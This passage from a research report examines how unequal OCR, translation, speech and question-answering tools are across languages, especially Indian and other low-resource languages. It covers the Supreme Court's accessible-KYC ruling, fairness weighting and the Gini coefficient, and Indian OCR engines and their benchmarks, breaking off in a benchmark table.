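Blind people in India have won a legal right to accessible identity checks, but the Supreme Court's orders do little about language. The case concerned "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which banks and phone companies must make before they open an account. It began in July 2023, when Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open an account at an ICICI Bank branch, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. The staff insisted that she blink for the camera, which she could not do. Blinking is one way to prove that the camera is filming a live person and not a photograph.

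The court ruled on 30 April 2025 in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, together with a related petition by Amar Jain. It held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life, and issued 20 directions, according to The Pioneer's *SC directs changes in KYC process for differently abled* (2025). Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* quotes eight of them, which require the following:

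- Banks and other regulated companies must follow official accessibility standards, and each department must appoint an officer responsible for compliance.
- These companies must have certified professionals audit their accessibility periodically, and must include blind people when they test a new app, website or feature.
- The Reserve Bank of India must issue guidelines on ways to prove that a customer is present other than blinking.
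- The Reserve Bank must also make clear that companies may check identity by video without requiring customers to blink.
- It must amend its rules to improve identity checks that use a one-time password.
- The government must keep the paper-based check available for people who need it.
- Authorities must offer sign language interpretation, captions and audio descriptions.
- Authorities must develop formats such as Braille, easy-to-read text and voice services for public notices and services.

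JurisHour's *Supreme Court Directs Inclusive Digital KYC For Acid Attack Survivors* reports that the court also directed companies to display notices about the alternative checks and train their staff in disability awareness, and directed the Reserve Bank to monitor compliance.

In their reasoning, the judges named "linguistic minorities" among the groups that the digital divide excludes. According to The Tribune's *Right to digital access part of right to life under Article 21*, they also wrote that "a scarcity of content in regional languages" helps to deny people in rural areas access to government services and welfare. But none of the directions quoted in these reports requires a company to offer any particular written or spoken language, and the only language they mention is sign language. A bank with a voice service only in English could therefore argue that it had complied, although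 a customer could cite the judges' reasoning against it.

Officials who carried out the judgment also treated it as solely about disability. Two weeks later, the Department of Telecommunications issued a circular, *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025), telling phone companies to comply. It describes the needs of blind people and acid attack survivors but does not mention language.

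The audits could also miss language problems. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that Lighthouse, Google's automatic accessibility checker, accepts image descriptions in the wrong language. They built an extension that compares the language of the descriptions with that of the visible page, and tried it on 10,000 sites from Bangladesh and Thailand. With this check included, the share of sites scoring above 90 out of 100 fell from 43% to 15.8%. They also cite a helpline site run by the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, whose Hindi version had almost all its visible text in Hindi but all its hidden descriptions in English. An auditor who relied on Lighthouse might miss this, though one using a Hindi screen reader would notice it.

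Misread names could cause a different kind of harm, which could also affect sighted people. Suppose a bank uses OCR to copy a customer's name from a Hindi document. Singh found that several systems confuse ब (*ba*) and व (*va*), which can turn विमला (Vimla) into बिमला (Bimla). Both are real names, so a spelling check would accept both. The name would then not match the customer's other records, and the bank might reject the application or ask for more documents. This customer is hypothetical, and neither Prasun's case nor the user studies above include anyone who lost an account or a benefit because of a misread name.

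The risk also depends on how the bank uses the output. If customers can see and correct the name before they submit the form, most sighted people will catch the mistake. Blind customers using a screen reader may miss it, because *Vimla* and *Bimla* sound almost the same. Many Indian identity documents also print the name in English, so a bank can avoid the problem by reading only that line.

### Moderation of text inside images

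Social media companies can use OCR to find threats, fraud or other banned content in pictures. An OCR engine extracts the words, and a filter checks them. If the engine returns nothing for a picture with Santali text in the Ol Chiki script, the filter has nothing to check, and a threat could stay online. If the engine returns text that is not in the picture, the filter might remove a harmless post. The second error is probably rarer, because the invented text would have to contain something the filter bans.

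Languages that share a script could cause subtler errors. The models tested by Gagnier and colleagues sometimes mistook Kazakh in Arabic letters for Persian. If a company's software did the same and then applied a Persian word list, it could miss a Kazakh insult or flag a harmless Kazakh word that resembles one on the list.

All of this is inference from how engines fail in tests, and none of the studies above examined moderation. The harm would also depend on a company's other safeguards. Users can report a post that the software missed, and a moderator who reads the language can restore one that it wrongly removed. Neither works well if the company employs nobody who knows the language.

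### Archives, courts and land records

People increasingly search for old documents by keyword. If OCR has misread a name in a document, a search for that name returns nothing, just as if the document did not exist.

The tests on Hindi give an idea of how often this could happen. If an engine reads a share *w* of the words correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that an exact search finds a two-word name that appears *m* times in a document is

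1 − (1 − *w*²)ᵐ

In tests by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Google's engine correctly read 87.4% of printed words and 73.3% of handwritten words. At those rates, a search for a two-word name that appears once has a 76% chance of finding it in print and a 54% chance in handwriting. If the name appears three times, the chances rise to 99% and 90%. The real chances are probably lower, because engines favour common words and names are often rare. Search software that accepts near matches would raise them.

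A land record may name its owner only once, so there may be no other entry to find if a model misreads it. The models that Hasan and colleagues tested did poorly at extracting the rows of handwritten Bangladeshi land records. An office that indexed its records with these models would probably make many of them impossible to find. But the researchers tested the models on sample records and did not study landowners who had lost a claim.

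One documented gap in legal text affects people who train or test translation systems with MILPaC, a collection of Indian legal texts. The collection lacks the passages in old Bengali type that OCR could not read. Lawyers can still read the printed Acts on paper, and the omission is not evidence that a court decided a case wrongly.

Better OCR engines are already giving blind readers access to some collections. Education21's *An online educational content available to visually challenged learners* describes Drishti, a library of academic books that is meant to cover 12 major Indian languages. Its developers use OCR engines from a national research programme. A library like this could help students such as Khatun if it includes their course books and the engines read them accurately.

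### How many people this affects

None of these studies estimates how many people OCR failures have harmed, and the population figures that researchers cite are poor substitutes. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.2 billion people with visual impairments, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. That figure includes many people who can read print with glasses. Whose Knowledge?'s *Bridging the Digital Divide by Building Accessible and Multilingual Tech* cites 204 to 306 million disabled people in South Asia, but this covers all disabilities.

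National figures can be far lower. Bhagat and colleagues cite figures that 2.21% of India's population is disabled and that 19% of disabled people there have a visual disability. Together, these give about 0.4% of the population, or roughly five million people at the time of the 2011 census. India and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of the world's blind and low-vision people live in India, which would imply a much larger number. The two groups evidently cite sources that define impairment differently.

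To estimate how many people are affected when text recognition lacks or misreads their language, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of people, in their own languages, what they had recently needed to read and whether they had managed to read it. Even an accurate count of blind people would not be enough. It would include many who have a relative who reads for them, an app that works in their language, or little need to read print, and it would leave out every sighted person whose name a bank gets wrong or whose land record a search fails to find.

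## How unequal AI tools are across languages, and when that is unfair

OCR is one of several AI tools that work better in some languages than in others. A Khmer speaker may also find that chatbots answer less accurately, translation programs change the meaning and phones make mistakes when transcribing speech. To compare these tools, researchers have to combine results from many languages into one number, which means deciding whose results count most.

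### Weighting languages by their speakers

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a measure that makes this decision explicit. They divide a tool's performance in each language by the best possible performance, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If no theoretical maximum is available, they use the best score anyone has reported. For translation, that was 70 BLEU between Serbian and Croatian, so a score of 35 counts as 0.5. Each language then gets a weight based on its number of speakers, n, raised to a power τ (tau), and the weights sum to one:

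weight of a language = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

overall score = sum of (weight × performance)

Suppose three languages have 100 million, 10 million and 1 million speakers, and an OCR engine scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05 in them. If τ is 1, the weights are proportional to the number of speakers:

(100 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.05) / 111 = 0.93

If τ is 0, every language has the same weight:

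(0.95 + 0.80 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.60

Halfway between, at τ = 0.5, the score is 0.85. The engine is the same in all three calculations.

Google's language list for Cloud Vision gives a real example. Of India's 22 scheduled languages, the list includes 14, or 64%. But the eight missing languages have only about 41 million speakers, according to the figures in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022). Weighted by speakers, coverage is 97%. (The figures include second and third languages, so they count many people more than once.)

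Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that performance may not be proportional to usefulness. An engine that improves from 0.05 to 0.10 is still useless, yet the measure rises as much as it would for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 in a language of the same size.

### The Gini coefficient

Khanuja and colleagues add the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a tool performs equally well in every language, and approaches 1 if it works in only one of many. It equals the average difference in performance between two languages picked at random, with repeats allowed, divided by twice the average performance. In the invented example, this gives 0.40 / (2 × 0.60) = 0.33.

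For English and the 22 scheduled Indian languages, the best models had an average Gini coefficient of about 0.77 over four language tasks. Estimates for global income are lower, at 0.61 to 0.68. However, most of the languages had no test for most of the tasks, and the researchers evidently counted the missing results as zero. An appendix also gives the coefficient for only the languages with tests. The table shows both figures for XLM-R, a language model trained on more than 100 languages.

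| Task | Languages with a test | Gini, tested languages | Gini, all 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | 10 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Answering questions | 4 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

If k of n languages have a test, and the coefficient among those is g, counting the rest as zero gives

1 − (k/n) × (1 − g)

For the last row, that is 1 − (3/23) × 0.95 = 0.88, which matches the published figure. The high average therefore mainly reflects missing tests. Models probably perform worse in the untested languages, but a missing test does not show that their performance there is zero.

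Missing tests are themselves a problem, because developers cannot easily improve performance they do not measure. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) describes tests for low-resource languages as often nonexistent and, where they do exist, as overestimating what models can do.

### Question answering

For *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google Research had professionals translate five existing tests into Southeast Asian languages. In the question-answering test, a model reads a passage and answers by copying words from it. The F1 score measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100. The high-resource languages are Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino, and the low-resource languages are Burmese, Khmer, Lao and five languages in Latin script.

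| Model | English | 4 high-resource languages | 8 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.9 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8 | 68.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.5 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 | 48.5 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 62.9 | 37.2 |

Gemini and Claude lost about 6 or 7 points between English and the low-resource group, while the two smallest models lost about half their scores. GPT-5.6 Luna scored low even in English because it often paraphrased the passage instead of quoting it. Scores also differed between scripts within the low-resource group. In a closer look at two models, Burmese, Khmer and Lao had the lowest question-answering scores, all below 75.

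In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, Da Silva and Eicher (2026) tested reading separately from writing by giving five models the same articles in 18 languages but keeping the questions and answers in English. The articles came from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in many languages that other publishers neglect. On the harder questions, the models scored an average of 0.456 with the English articles and 0.078 lower with the others, a loss of about 17%.

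Most of that loss had little to do with a shortage of digital text. Portuguese, which has plenty, scored 0.061 below English, and the 16 other languages lost only 0.016 more on average. Part of the drop in Portuguese may come from the scoring, which counts words shared with an English reference answer. A model that reads the article in English can reuse its words, while one that reads it in Portuguese may choose a synonym. Gaps did tend to be larger in languages with fewer digital resources, but da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive link with script or with the number of tokens a language needs.

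### Translation

Translation results fall much more steeply. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026), models translated 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another AI model then compared each result with the original and subtracted points for errors. A text passed if it kept at least 80 of 100 points.

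Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, passed 97.0% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages and 94.7% on the middle group, but averaged 59.2% on the two low-resource chains. It passed 78.5% of the time on the African chain (Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic) but only 40.0% on the South American one (Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani). No other model averaged more than 32.0% on these two chains.

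The test is harsh because each text goes through five translations and one bad step can ruin it. If the steps failed independently, a 59% pass rate would mean that each step succeeded about 90% of the time. Someone who only wants a Swahili letter translated into English could expect better results than the pass rate suggests.

Skorobogat and colleagues also argue that many multilingual tests measure the wrong thing. Across six versions of three models, scores on a translated mathematics test closely followed scores on an English one, but had almost no relation to how highly users rated the models' answers in other languages. Six versions are a small sample, but the argument is a reason not to rely on the mathematics results in *DeepSEA*, where Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in the low-resource languages.

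*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) covers far more languages. It presents Meta's translation models for more than 1,600 languages and compares them with other models that anyone can download. On a test in 275 languages, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.1 on chrF++ when translating into English from well-resourced languages, and 38.7 from low-resource ones. When translating from English, it scored 60.7 and 30.8. Models can often understand a language that they cannot write. When translating the Bible from English, older systems produced close to random output in all but their best 300 to 400 languages. The new models stayed above that level in about 1,200, though the automatic measures could not show whether the translations were grammatical.

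### Speech recognition

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, describes a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. In one analysis of 1,570 languages, the recogniser had a character error rate (CER) of 10% or less in 78% of them. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training data. The CER was below 10% in 236 of the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, but in only 195 of the 546 with less than 10 hours.

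Microsoft researchers tested 52 downloadable speech models on 39 African languages for *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026). The best models, from the Omnilingual family, got about one word in three wrong in a typical language. For models other than Omnilingual and Meta's older MMS models, the median word error rate was at least 96%. As with OCR, a language can seem unsupported or fairly well supported depending on which model someone uses.

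Muchai and colleagues also report that languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Amharic, had the worst results, and suggest that the scripts make recognition harder. But 19 of the 52 models were trained only on English. A model that can output only Latin letters will get almost every Amharic character wrong, even if it identifies the sounds correctly. Excluding the English-only models only slightly reduced the differences between language families.

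Speech models can also write in the wrong script. Keren and colleagues found that telling their model the language of the audio largely solved the problem, so the model had apparently learned the languages but was mixing them up. Similar hints about images, however, barely helped GPT-4.1.

Good results on standard recordings may not carry over to daily life. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) used recent YouTube videos with several speakers and background noise, and found that systems with good scores on standard tests still struggled with regional and low-resource speech. The gap also exists in wealthier countries. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (López, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on five languages of Spain and Portugal, and found that they performed markedly worse on Basque than on the others.

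### Are the gaps narrowing?

The best translation and speech systems have improved in languages that older ones handled badly. Gemma 3 27B, a model that Google lets anyone download, passed 1.0% of the round-trip tests on low-resource chains, and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, passed 32.0%. The pass rate on well-resourced chains rose less, from 72.7% to 89.0%. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that their best model translates passably into English from 440 languages, compared with 221 for an earlier Meta system. But all their models reached a "good" standard in only about 130 languages, so the progress was in languages that moved from unusable to passable.

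Keren and colleagues compared their speech recognition model with Whisper large-v3, an older system from OpenAI. Across about 80 languages, the average character error rate was 22.6% for Whisper and 5.6% for the new model. On eight well-resourced languages, Whisper did slightly better, at 2.0% against 2.4%.

The change in question answering is smaller. The gap between English and the low-resource Southeast Asian languages fell from 7.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 6.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but two versions of one model are weak evidence of a trend.

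OCR has no comparable record, because researchers have not run successive generations of models on the same wide range of scripts. In the test of 158 scripts, dots.mocr read low-resource scripts no better than its predecessor, which hints at a lack of progress, though this is only one pair of models.

### Is text recognition more unequal than other tools?

The table shows the best OCR result alongside results for the other tools. The measures differ, so the size of the drop in each row is more informative than the scores.

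| Tool | Measure | Well-resourced | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (Han and colleagues) | F1 | 87.9 (English) | 81.7 |
| Round-trip translation (Skorobogat and colleagues) | texts that pass | 97.0% | 59.2% |
| Speech recognition (Keren and colleagues) | languages with a CER below 10% | 95% | 36% |
| OCR (Kargaran and colleagues) | sentences with a CER of 5% or less | 95.3% (Latin) | 7.7% |

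The last row counts scripts, many of them ancient, while the others count languages that people still speak, so the much larger inequality for OCR is not directly comparable. For eight low-resource scripts with many users, the same OCR model averaged 63%, close to the result for translation.

Across languages in India, OCR can be about as equal as other language tools. If performance is 100 minus the error score on Krutrim's scanned books in ten languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a Gini coefficient of 0.04, similar to the figures for tested languages in the earlier table. GPT-4o is less equal, at 0.21 on the same pages. These numbers are rough because the books differ between languages.

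Counting by language would change the comparison again. Thousands of languages use the Latin script, and an OCR engine trained on English and Spanish can read most letters on a page of Quechua or Guarani, though it may drop unfamiliar accents. A speech or translation model has to learn each of those languages. OCR is therefore probably less unequal than translation among languages that share a widely used script, but much more unequal for people whose language has its own script. A Khmer speaker can get reasonable answers about typed Khmer text from some current models, but the models that Kargaran and colleagues tested failed on most Khmer sentences in images.

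### How τ expresses a moral position

Setting τ to 1 treats every speaker equally, which sounds fair. But it adds up benefits without regard to who receives them. In the invented example, raising the largest language from 0.95 to 0.96 would improve the overall score more than giving the million speakers of the smallest language a perfect engine, because

100 million × 0.01 > 1 million × 0.95

Setting τ to 0 gives every language equal weight, so each speaker of a small language counts much more than each speaker of a large one. The weight per speaker is proportional to n^(τ − 1). At τ = 0, each speaker of the smallest language counts 100 times as much as each speaker of the largest. At τ = 0.5, each counts ten times as much.

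Anyone who chooses a low τ needs a reason. One possible reason is that languages have value beyond their usefulness to individual speakers. Keren and colleagues warn that a lack of digital tools may push young people towards dominant languages, and the loss of a language also affects people who do not speak it. Another possible reason is that speakers of small languages often have fewer books, teachers and apps to fall back on, though this varies by community, and the number of speakers is only a rough indicator of what a community has.

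The choice of τ determines where a developer should work first. If the developer could perfect the engine for only one of the three languages, the measure would favour the largest when τ is above about 0.64 and the smallest when it is below. In Blasi and colleagues' analysis of real tasks, the priorities at high values of τ included Mandarin and Hindi. Intermediate values favoured languages with many speakers and poor tools, such as Amharic and Yoruba, and low values favoured small languages, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. The calculation leaves out the cost of the work, which could change the order.

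### Equal service for equal need

A Santali speaker with a hospital form to read needs OCR as much as a Hindi speaker with the same form, regardless of how many other people speak Santali. If fairness means giving equal service to people with equal needs, the present gaps are unfair, whatever caused them.

One reply is that equality by itself can be worthless. If the engine in the example got worse until it scored 0.05 in all three languages, the Gini coefficient would fall to zero and nobody would be better off. Withdrawing Hindi OCR until Santali OCR is ready would be absurd for the same reason. A better version of the argument is that people with the worst service should have priority, which is compatible with good service for others. No value of τ fully reflects this priority, since the weights depend on how many people speak a language, not on how badly the tool serves them.

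Communities also do not always have the same need for OCR. Many Santali speakers read Hindi or Bengali, and some communities may not want the tool. Keren and colleagues describe concerns that outsiders collect recordings of a language and return little to its speakers. They conclude that developers should work with communities and pay them rather than stay away. For OCR, that means asking speakers which documents they need to read before deciding what the speakers are owed.

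### Can small markets repay the cost?

Companies can answer that they are not charities. A small or poor community may never generate enough revenue to cover the fixed costs of supporting its language. Keren and colleagues report the same reasoning among speech researchers, who see the work as expensive and unlikely to improve their benchmark scores.

Cost explains why a company might leave a language out, but does not show that the result is fair. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate GDP of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. Markets respond to what people can pay, and people who need a free reading app may be the least able to pay for one. Cost is therefore more a reason for someone else, such as a government or a foundation, to pay than a reason to leave people without service.

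The cost may also be lower than companies assume. Keren and colleagues held back 32 languages from training, then gave their model ten transcribed examples with each new recording. Its average character error rate was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for a model without examples. Khanuja and colleagues found that spreading a small budget across languages can be efficient. A model trained to recognise names from 1,000 labelled examples, divided equally among seven languages, had a speaker-weighted score of 74.1 across ten languages, while training on 10,000 examples in English alone gave a score of 70.5. Both results concern tools other than OCR, and an OCR engine that has to learn a new script may need far more than ten examples.

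Keren and colleagues also argue that not building for a language "is itself a decision" and that it deepens existing divides. That is true, but every company leaves useful things undone, usually without wronging anyone. Leaving out a language is more serious when a company has made people depend on its product, or when it could add the language cheaply.

### Public bodies and dominant suppliers

Governments have less freedom than companies to choose whom they serve. A citizen cannot take a tax form or a land claim to a competitor. If an office requires people to upload documents and its software cannot read their language, the office has created the problem. India's constitution lists Santali as a scheduled language, so the central government would struggle to argue that Santali speakers were too few to consider.

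A government cannot support every language in every program, however, and it does not have to. Its duty is to let people use the service, and a clerk who reads the document may fulfil that duty better than a poor OCR engine. India's Supreme Court took a similar approach to disability when it ordered the government to keep a paper-based identity check for people who need one. A duty that covered only officially recognised languages would also leave out languages such as Bhojpuri, which has many speakers but is not a scheduled language.

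Dominant companies fall somewhere in between. Many countries require a national postal or telephone company to serve remote villages at ordinary prices, partly because the villagers have no other supplier. One could argue that Apple and Google have a similar duty, since most phones run their software, but only where users lack alternatives. An iPhone owner whose language is missing from Live Text may be able to install another app that reads it, which weakens the case for requiring Apple to support the language.

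A dominant company could still have less demanding duties, such as publishing error rates for each language, giving competing engines the same access to the camera and screen as its own, and letting outsiders add languages. Keren and colleagues designed their speech system so that communities could extend it with their own recordings. A strict rule to support every language might have a worse effect, because a company could comply by listing more languages and shipping engines that barely work for them.

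### Is partial support better than none?

Defenders of a weak engine can argue that some help is better than none. Keren and colleagues make this case for speech, where even a modest recogniser could make an archive of recorded folktales searchable. For scanned books, too, a search that finds three-quarters of the pages containing a name is far more useful than no search, and a reader can check each result against the scan.

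The argument fails when mistakes are harmful and hard to notice. Suppose a correct reading brings a benefit b, an unnoticed mistake does harm h, and the engine is right with probability p. On average, using it is better than going without only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, or

p > h / (b + h)

If an unnoticed mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct reading does good, the engine has to be right more than 90% of the time to do more good than harm. A blind person reading a medicine label is in this position, but a sighted historian searching an archive usually is not, so the same engine can be dangerous for the blind person and still worth offering to the historian.

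A clear warning reduces the harm, because users who know that an engine often misreads their language can ask someone to check the results. Google's "experimental" label gives some warning, but people who use the engine through another company's app may never see it. Partial support is hardest to defend when an office treats it as complete and removes the clerk who used to read the forms.

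## Whether building for a language closes the gap

Developers can improve OCR in a neglected language by training an existing model on it, correcting an engine's output, or building a new engine. Indian researchers and companies have tried all three. Their results are more direct evidence than comparisons between languages, because these developers changed something and measured the effect. But some published only the finished engine's score, with nothing to compare it to, and most chose their own test pages.

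### Training an existing model on Hindi

Bhattacharyya and colleagues built HindiOCR-VLM from GOT OCR 2.0, a small vision-language model trained on Chinese and English documents. They left its image encoder unchanged and adapted only the decoder, which writes the text. Retraining the whole decoder would have been expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each layer of the decoder multiplies its input, x, by a large matrix of numbers, W. LoRA keeps W fixed, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to the result:

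output = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

The rank, r, is the width of the thin matrices, and α controls how much weight the addition gets. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set r to 8 and α to 32. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W would contain a million numbers, and B and A together 16,000.

The table gives the percentage of words that each system read correctly. The specialised engines are older Indian ones, each built for one kind of text.

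| System | Print | Handwriting | Signs and other text in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's OCR | 87.4 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Specialised engines | 87.3 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| HindiOCR-VLM | 91.3 | 75.2 | 67.2 |

A university team using two graphics cards beat Google on print and narrowly on handwriting, but not on signs. The paper gives no Hindi score for GOT OCR 2.0 before LoRA training, so the gain from the training is unknown. It was probably large, since the original model was trained only on Chinese and English. Pipatanakul's experiment on Thai gives a clearer before-and-after comparison.

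The encoder, trained on Chinese and English pages and left unchanged, still gave the decoder enough detail to learn Devanagari. This is further evidence that the shapes of the script are not the main obstacle. However, the team needed a lot of labelled Hindi, including 1.1 million images of single words and 3,634 full pages, and few languages have that much labelled data.

Other choices also affected the results. A version that read whole printed pages in one step got 84.7% of the words right, worse than Google, while one that received words already cut out by a separate detector got 90.8%. The whole-page version needed 350,000 training steps when it started with single words and moved on to lines, paragraphs and pages. A version trained on everything at once needed 800,000 steps and reached only 82.4%. The starting model also mattered. After 20,000 steps of the same training, GOT OCR 2.0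 predicted 98% of tokens correctly, while Phi-3 Vision, a larger general-purpose model, predicted 57%.

### Languages with 25 pages

Much smaller datasets can be enough when a language shares Hindi's script, Devanagari. In *Printed OCR for Extremely Low-resource Indic Languages*, Sarkar, Mondal and colleagues collected 20 to 25 scanned pages for each of eight such languages, including Maithili, Dogri, Bodo and Konkani, which are not on Google's list. They started with a classical engine trained on Hindi and trained it further on these pages and, for most of the languages, on artificial images. The resulting engines correctly read between 80% (Sindhi) and 94% (Bodo) of the words on real pages.

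Scores on a new book would probably be lower. The researchers split the words at random into training and test sets, so many test words must have come from the same pages as the training words, in the same type. They also cut out each word by hand, so the engine did not have to find it. They do not report how well the Hindi engine did before the extra training, but they show that it could not read letters that Hindi lacks, such as ॻ and ॿ in Sindhi.

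No related engine recognises Ol Chiki, the script used for Santali, so Sarkar and colleagues trained a new one on 19,811 artificial word images. They made these by pasting Santali text into Microsoft Word, varying the size, spacing and colour, and cutting up the pages. The engine read 90.6% of the words in other images made the same way. They did not test it on real print because they had too few images of printed Santali words.

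### Correcting the output afterwards

Singh tested post-correction by training ByT5-small, a language model that processes text byte by byte, on 6,000 pairs of EasyOCR output and correct Hindi text. Singh then applied the trained model to the output of EasyOCR and three vision-language models.

| Engine and images | CER before and after | chrF++ before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR, clean | 2.8% → 2.6% | 93.6 → 95.0 |
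| EasyOCR, noisy | 3.0% → 2.7% | 93.3 → 94.9 |
| EasyOCR, blurred | 3.1% → 3.5% | 93.0 → 94.4 |
| EasyOCR, low resolution | 3.1% → 4.5% | 93.2 → 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, clean | 2.4% → 3.0% | 93.3 → 93.0 |
| Unlimited-OCR, clean | 3.2% → 4.9% | 91.0 → 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, clean | 3.6% → 5.6% | 93.8 → 92.4 |

Singh reports that the corrector improved EasyOCR's output by 1.2 to 1.5 chrF++ points, although his own figures range from 0.9 to 1.7. On blurred and low-resolution images, it also increased the character error rate, so it fixed some words and damaged others. He describes its effect on the other three engines as neutral or harmful, but it made both scores worse for all of them. This is unsurprising because those engines make different mistakes from EasyOCR. An engine's maker would need to train a new corrector whenever an update changed the engine's errors.

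Bhandari and Harit avoid this training in *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction*. They give a general language model the faulty sentence along with five earlier errors and their corrections. To choose the five, their program looks for stored sentences that share three-character sequences with the new one, and gives rare sequences more weight:

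weight of a sequence = ln((M − m + 0.5) / (m + 0.5) + 1)

M is the number of stored sentences and m is the number that contain the sequence. In a bank of 500 sentences, a sequence that occurs in five of them counts about 6.5 times as much as one that occurs in 250.

The method looks for similar mistakes, whatever the sentences are about. For example, Tesseract misread जीत (*jīt*, "win") as नीत in a sentence about the cricketer Vivian Richards. The program found a sentence about a different cricketer in which Tesseract had made the same mistake. With such examples, the model Gemma-3-27B cut the share of wrong words in the Richards sentence from 64% to 9%, but still got *Vivian* wrong.

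The table shows results on 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Marathi newspaper sentences. The researchers rendered the sentences as images, damaged the images and read them with Tesseract. Each cell gives the word error rate, then the character error rate.

| Corrected by | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% / 12.4% | 35.1% / 9.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% / 18.5% | 35.0% / 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3% / 12.2% | 29.2% / 9.9% |
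| Sarvam-m (24B) | 26.7% / 14.6% | 30.5% / 11.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.7% / 9.3% | 26.7% / 10.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.2% / 7.4% | 23.4% / 8.9% |

The researchers conclude that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters do not reliably help. Llama-3.2-3B slightly reduced the number of wrong Hindi words but raised the character error rate by half, because it replaced misspelled words with fluent wrong ones. Readers can often guess what a misspelled word should have been, so this may be a bad trade. Size alone did not decide the outcome, since Sarvam-m, a 24-billion-parameter model specialised in Indian languages, did worse than the smaller Gemma-3-12B.

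Even the best model barely changed the Marathi character error rate. When Gemma-3-27B had no examples, it replaced one Marathi sentence with an unrelated one about an interruption to the water supply in Nagpur. Names were the hardest category for every model, because the stored corrections don't show how to spell names they don't contain. Banks and land offices would therefore benefit least, since they need names above all.

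Correction by a large model also makes little sense if a better engine is available. Gemma-3-27B has over 30 times as many parameters as the reading component of IndicOCR, a new Indian engine that reads 96% of printed Hindi words correctly on its makers' benchmark. The corrected Tesseract text still had about one word in six wrong, although the test sentences were different. Post-correction is more useful for a library that has old OCR text but no longer has the scans.

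### Engines built for Indian languages

Indian researchers have worked on OCR since the 1970s, according to Sarkar and colleagues. *Towards Deployable OCR Models for Indic Languages* describes a set of neural-network engines and a public collection of 1.2 million labelled word images in 13 languages. The engines beat publicly available OCR tools in eight of the 13 languages.

The government's language-technology programme, Bhashini, funded HindiOCR-VLM and offers the engines of Sarkar and colleagues to the public as an online service.

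Two vision-language systems that cover English and India's 22 scheduled languages followed in 2026. Sarvam AI launched Sarvam Vision in February, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI unveils Sarvam Vision, a multilingual document intelligence model* (2026). Version 2.1 came out in September, as did IndicOCR. AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, built IndicOCR with Bodhan AI, a centre for AI in education at the same institute.

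Both systems divide the page before they read it. Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat's *IndicOCR* (2026) describes a small model that finds the blocks on a page, sorts them into 37 types, such as titles, tables and multiple-choice questions, and puts them in reading order. A second model, with 0.8 billion parameters, transcribes each block. Its developers started from a general model by the Chinese company Alibaba but used the tokeniser from Sarvam-30B, which needs far fewer tokens for Indian scripts. They did not publish a comparison with the original tokeniser, so the effect of the change on accuracy is unknown. By default, IndicOCR skips advertisements, charts and running headers, which a blind newspaper reader might want to hear.

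### Two benchmarks by two makers

Each maker published its own benchmark. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Vision* uses 20,267 samples from documents dating from 1800 to the present. Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat do not describe how they chose their pages, but they tested Sarvam Vision alongside IndicOCR, so their benchmark comes closest to an outside test of Sarvam's engine on print. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100 minus the word error rate.

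| Language | IndicOCR, Bodhan test | Sarvam Vision, Bodhan test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Bodhan test | Sarvam Vision, Sarvam test | Gemini 3 Pro, Sarvam test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | 96.6 | 97.7 | – | – |
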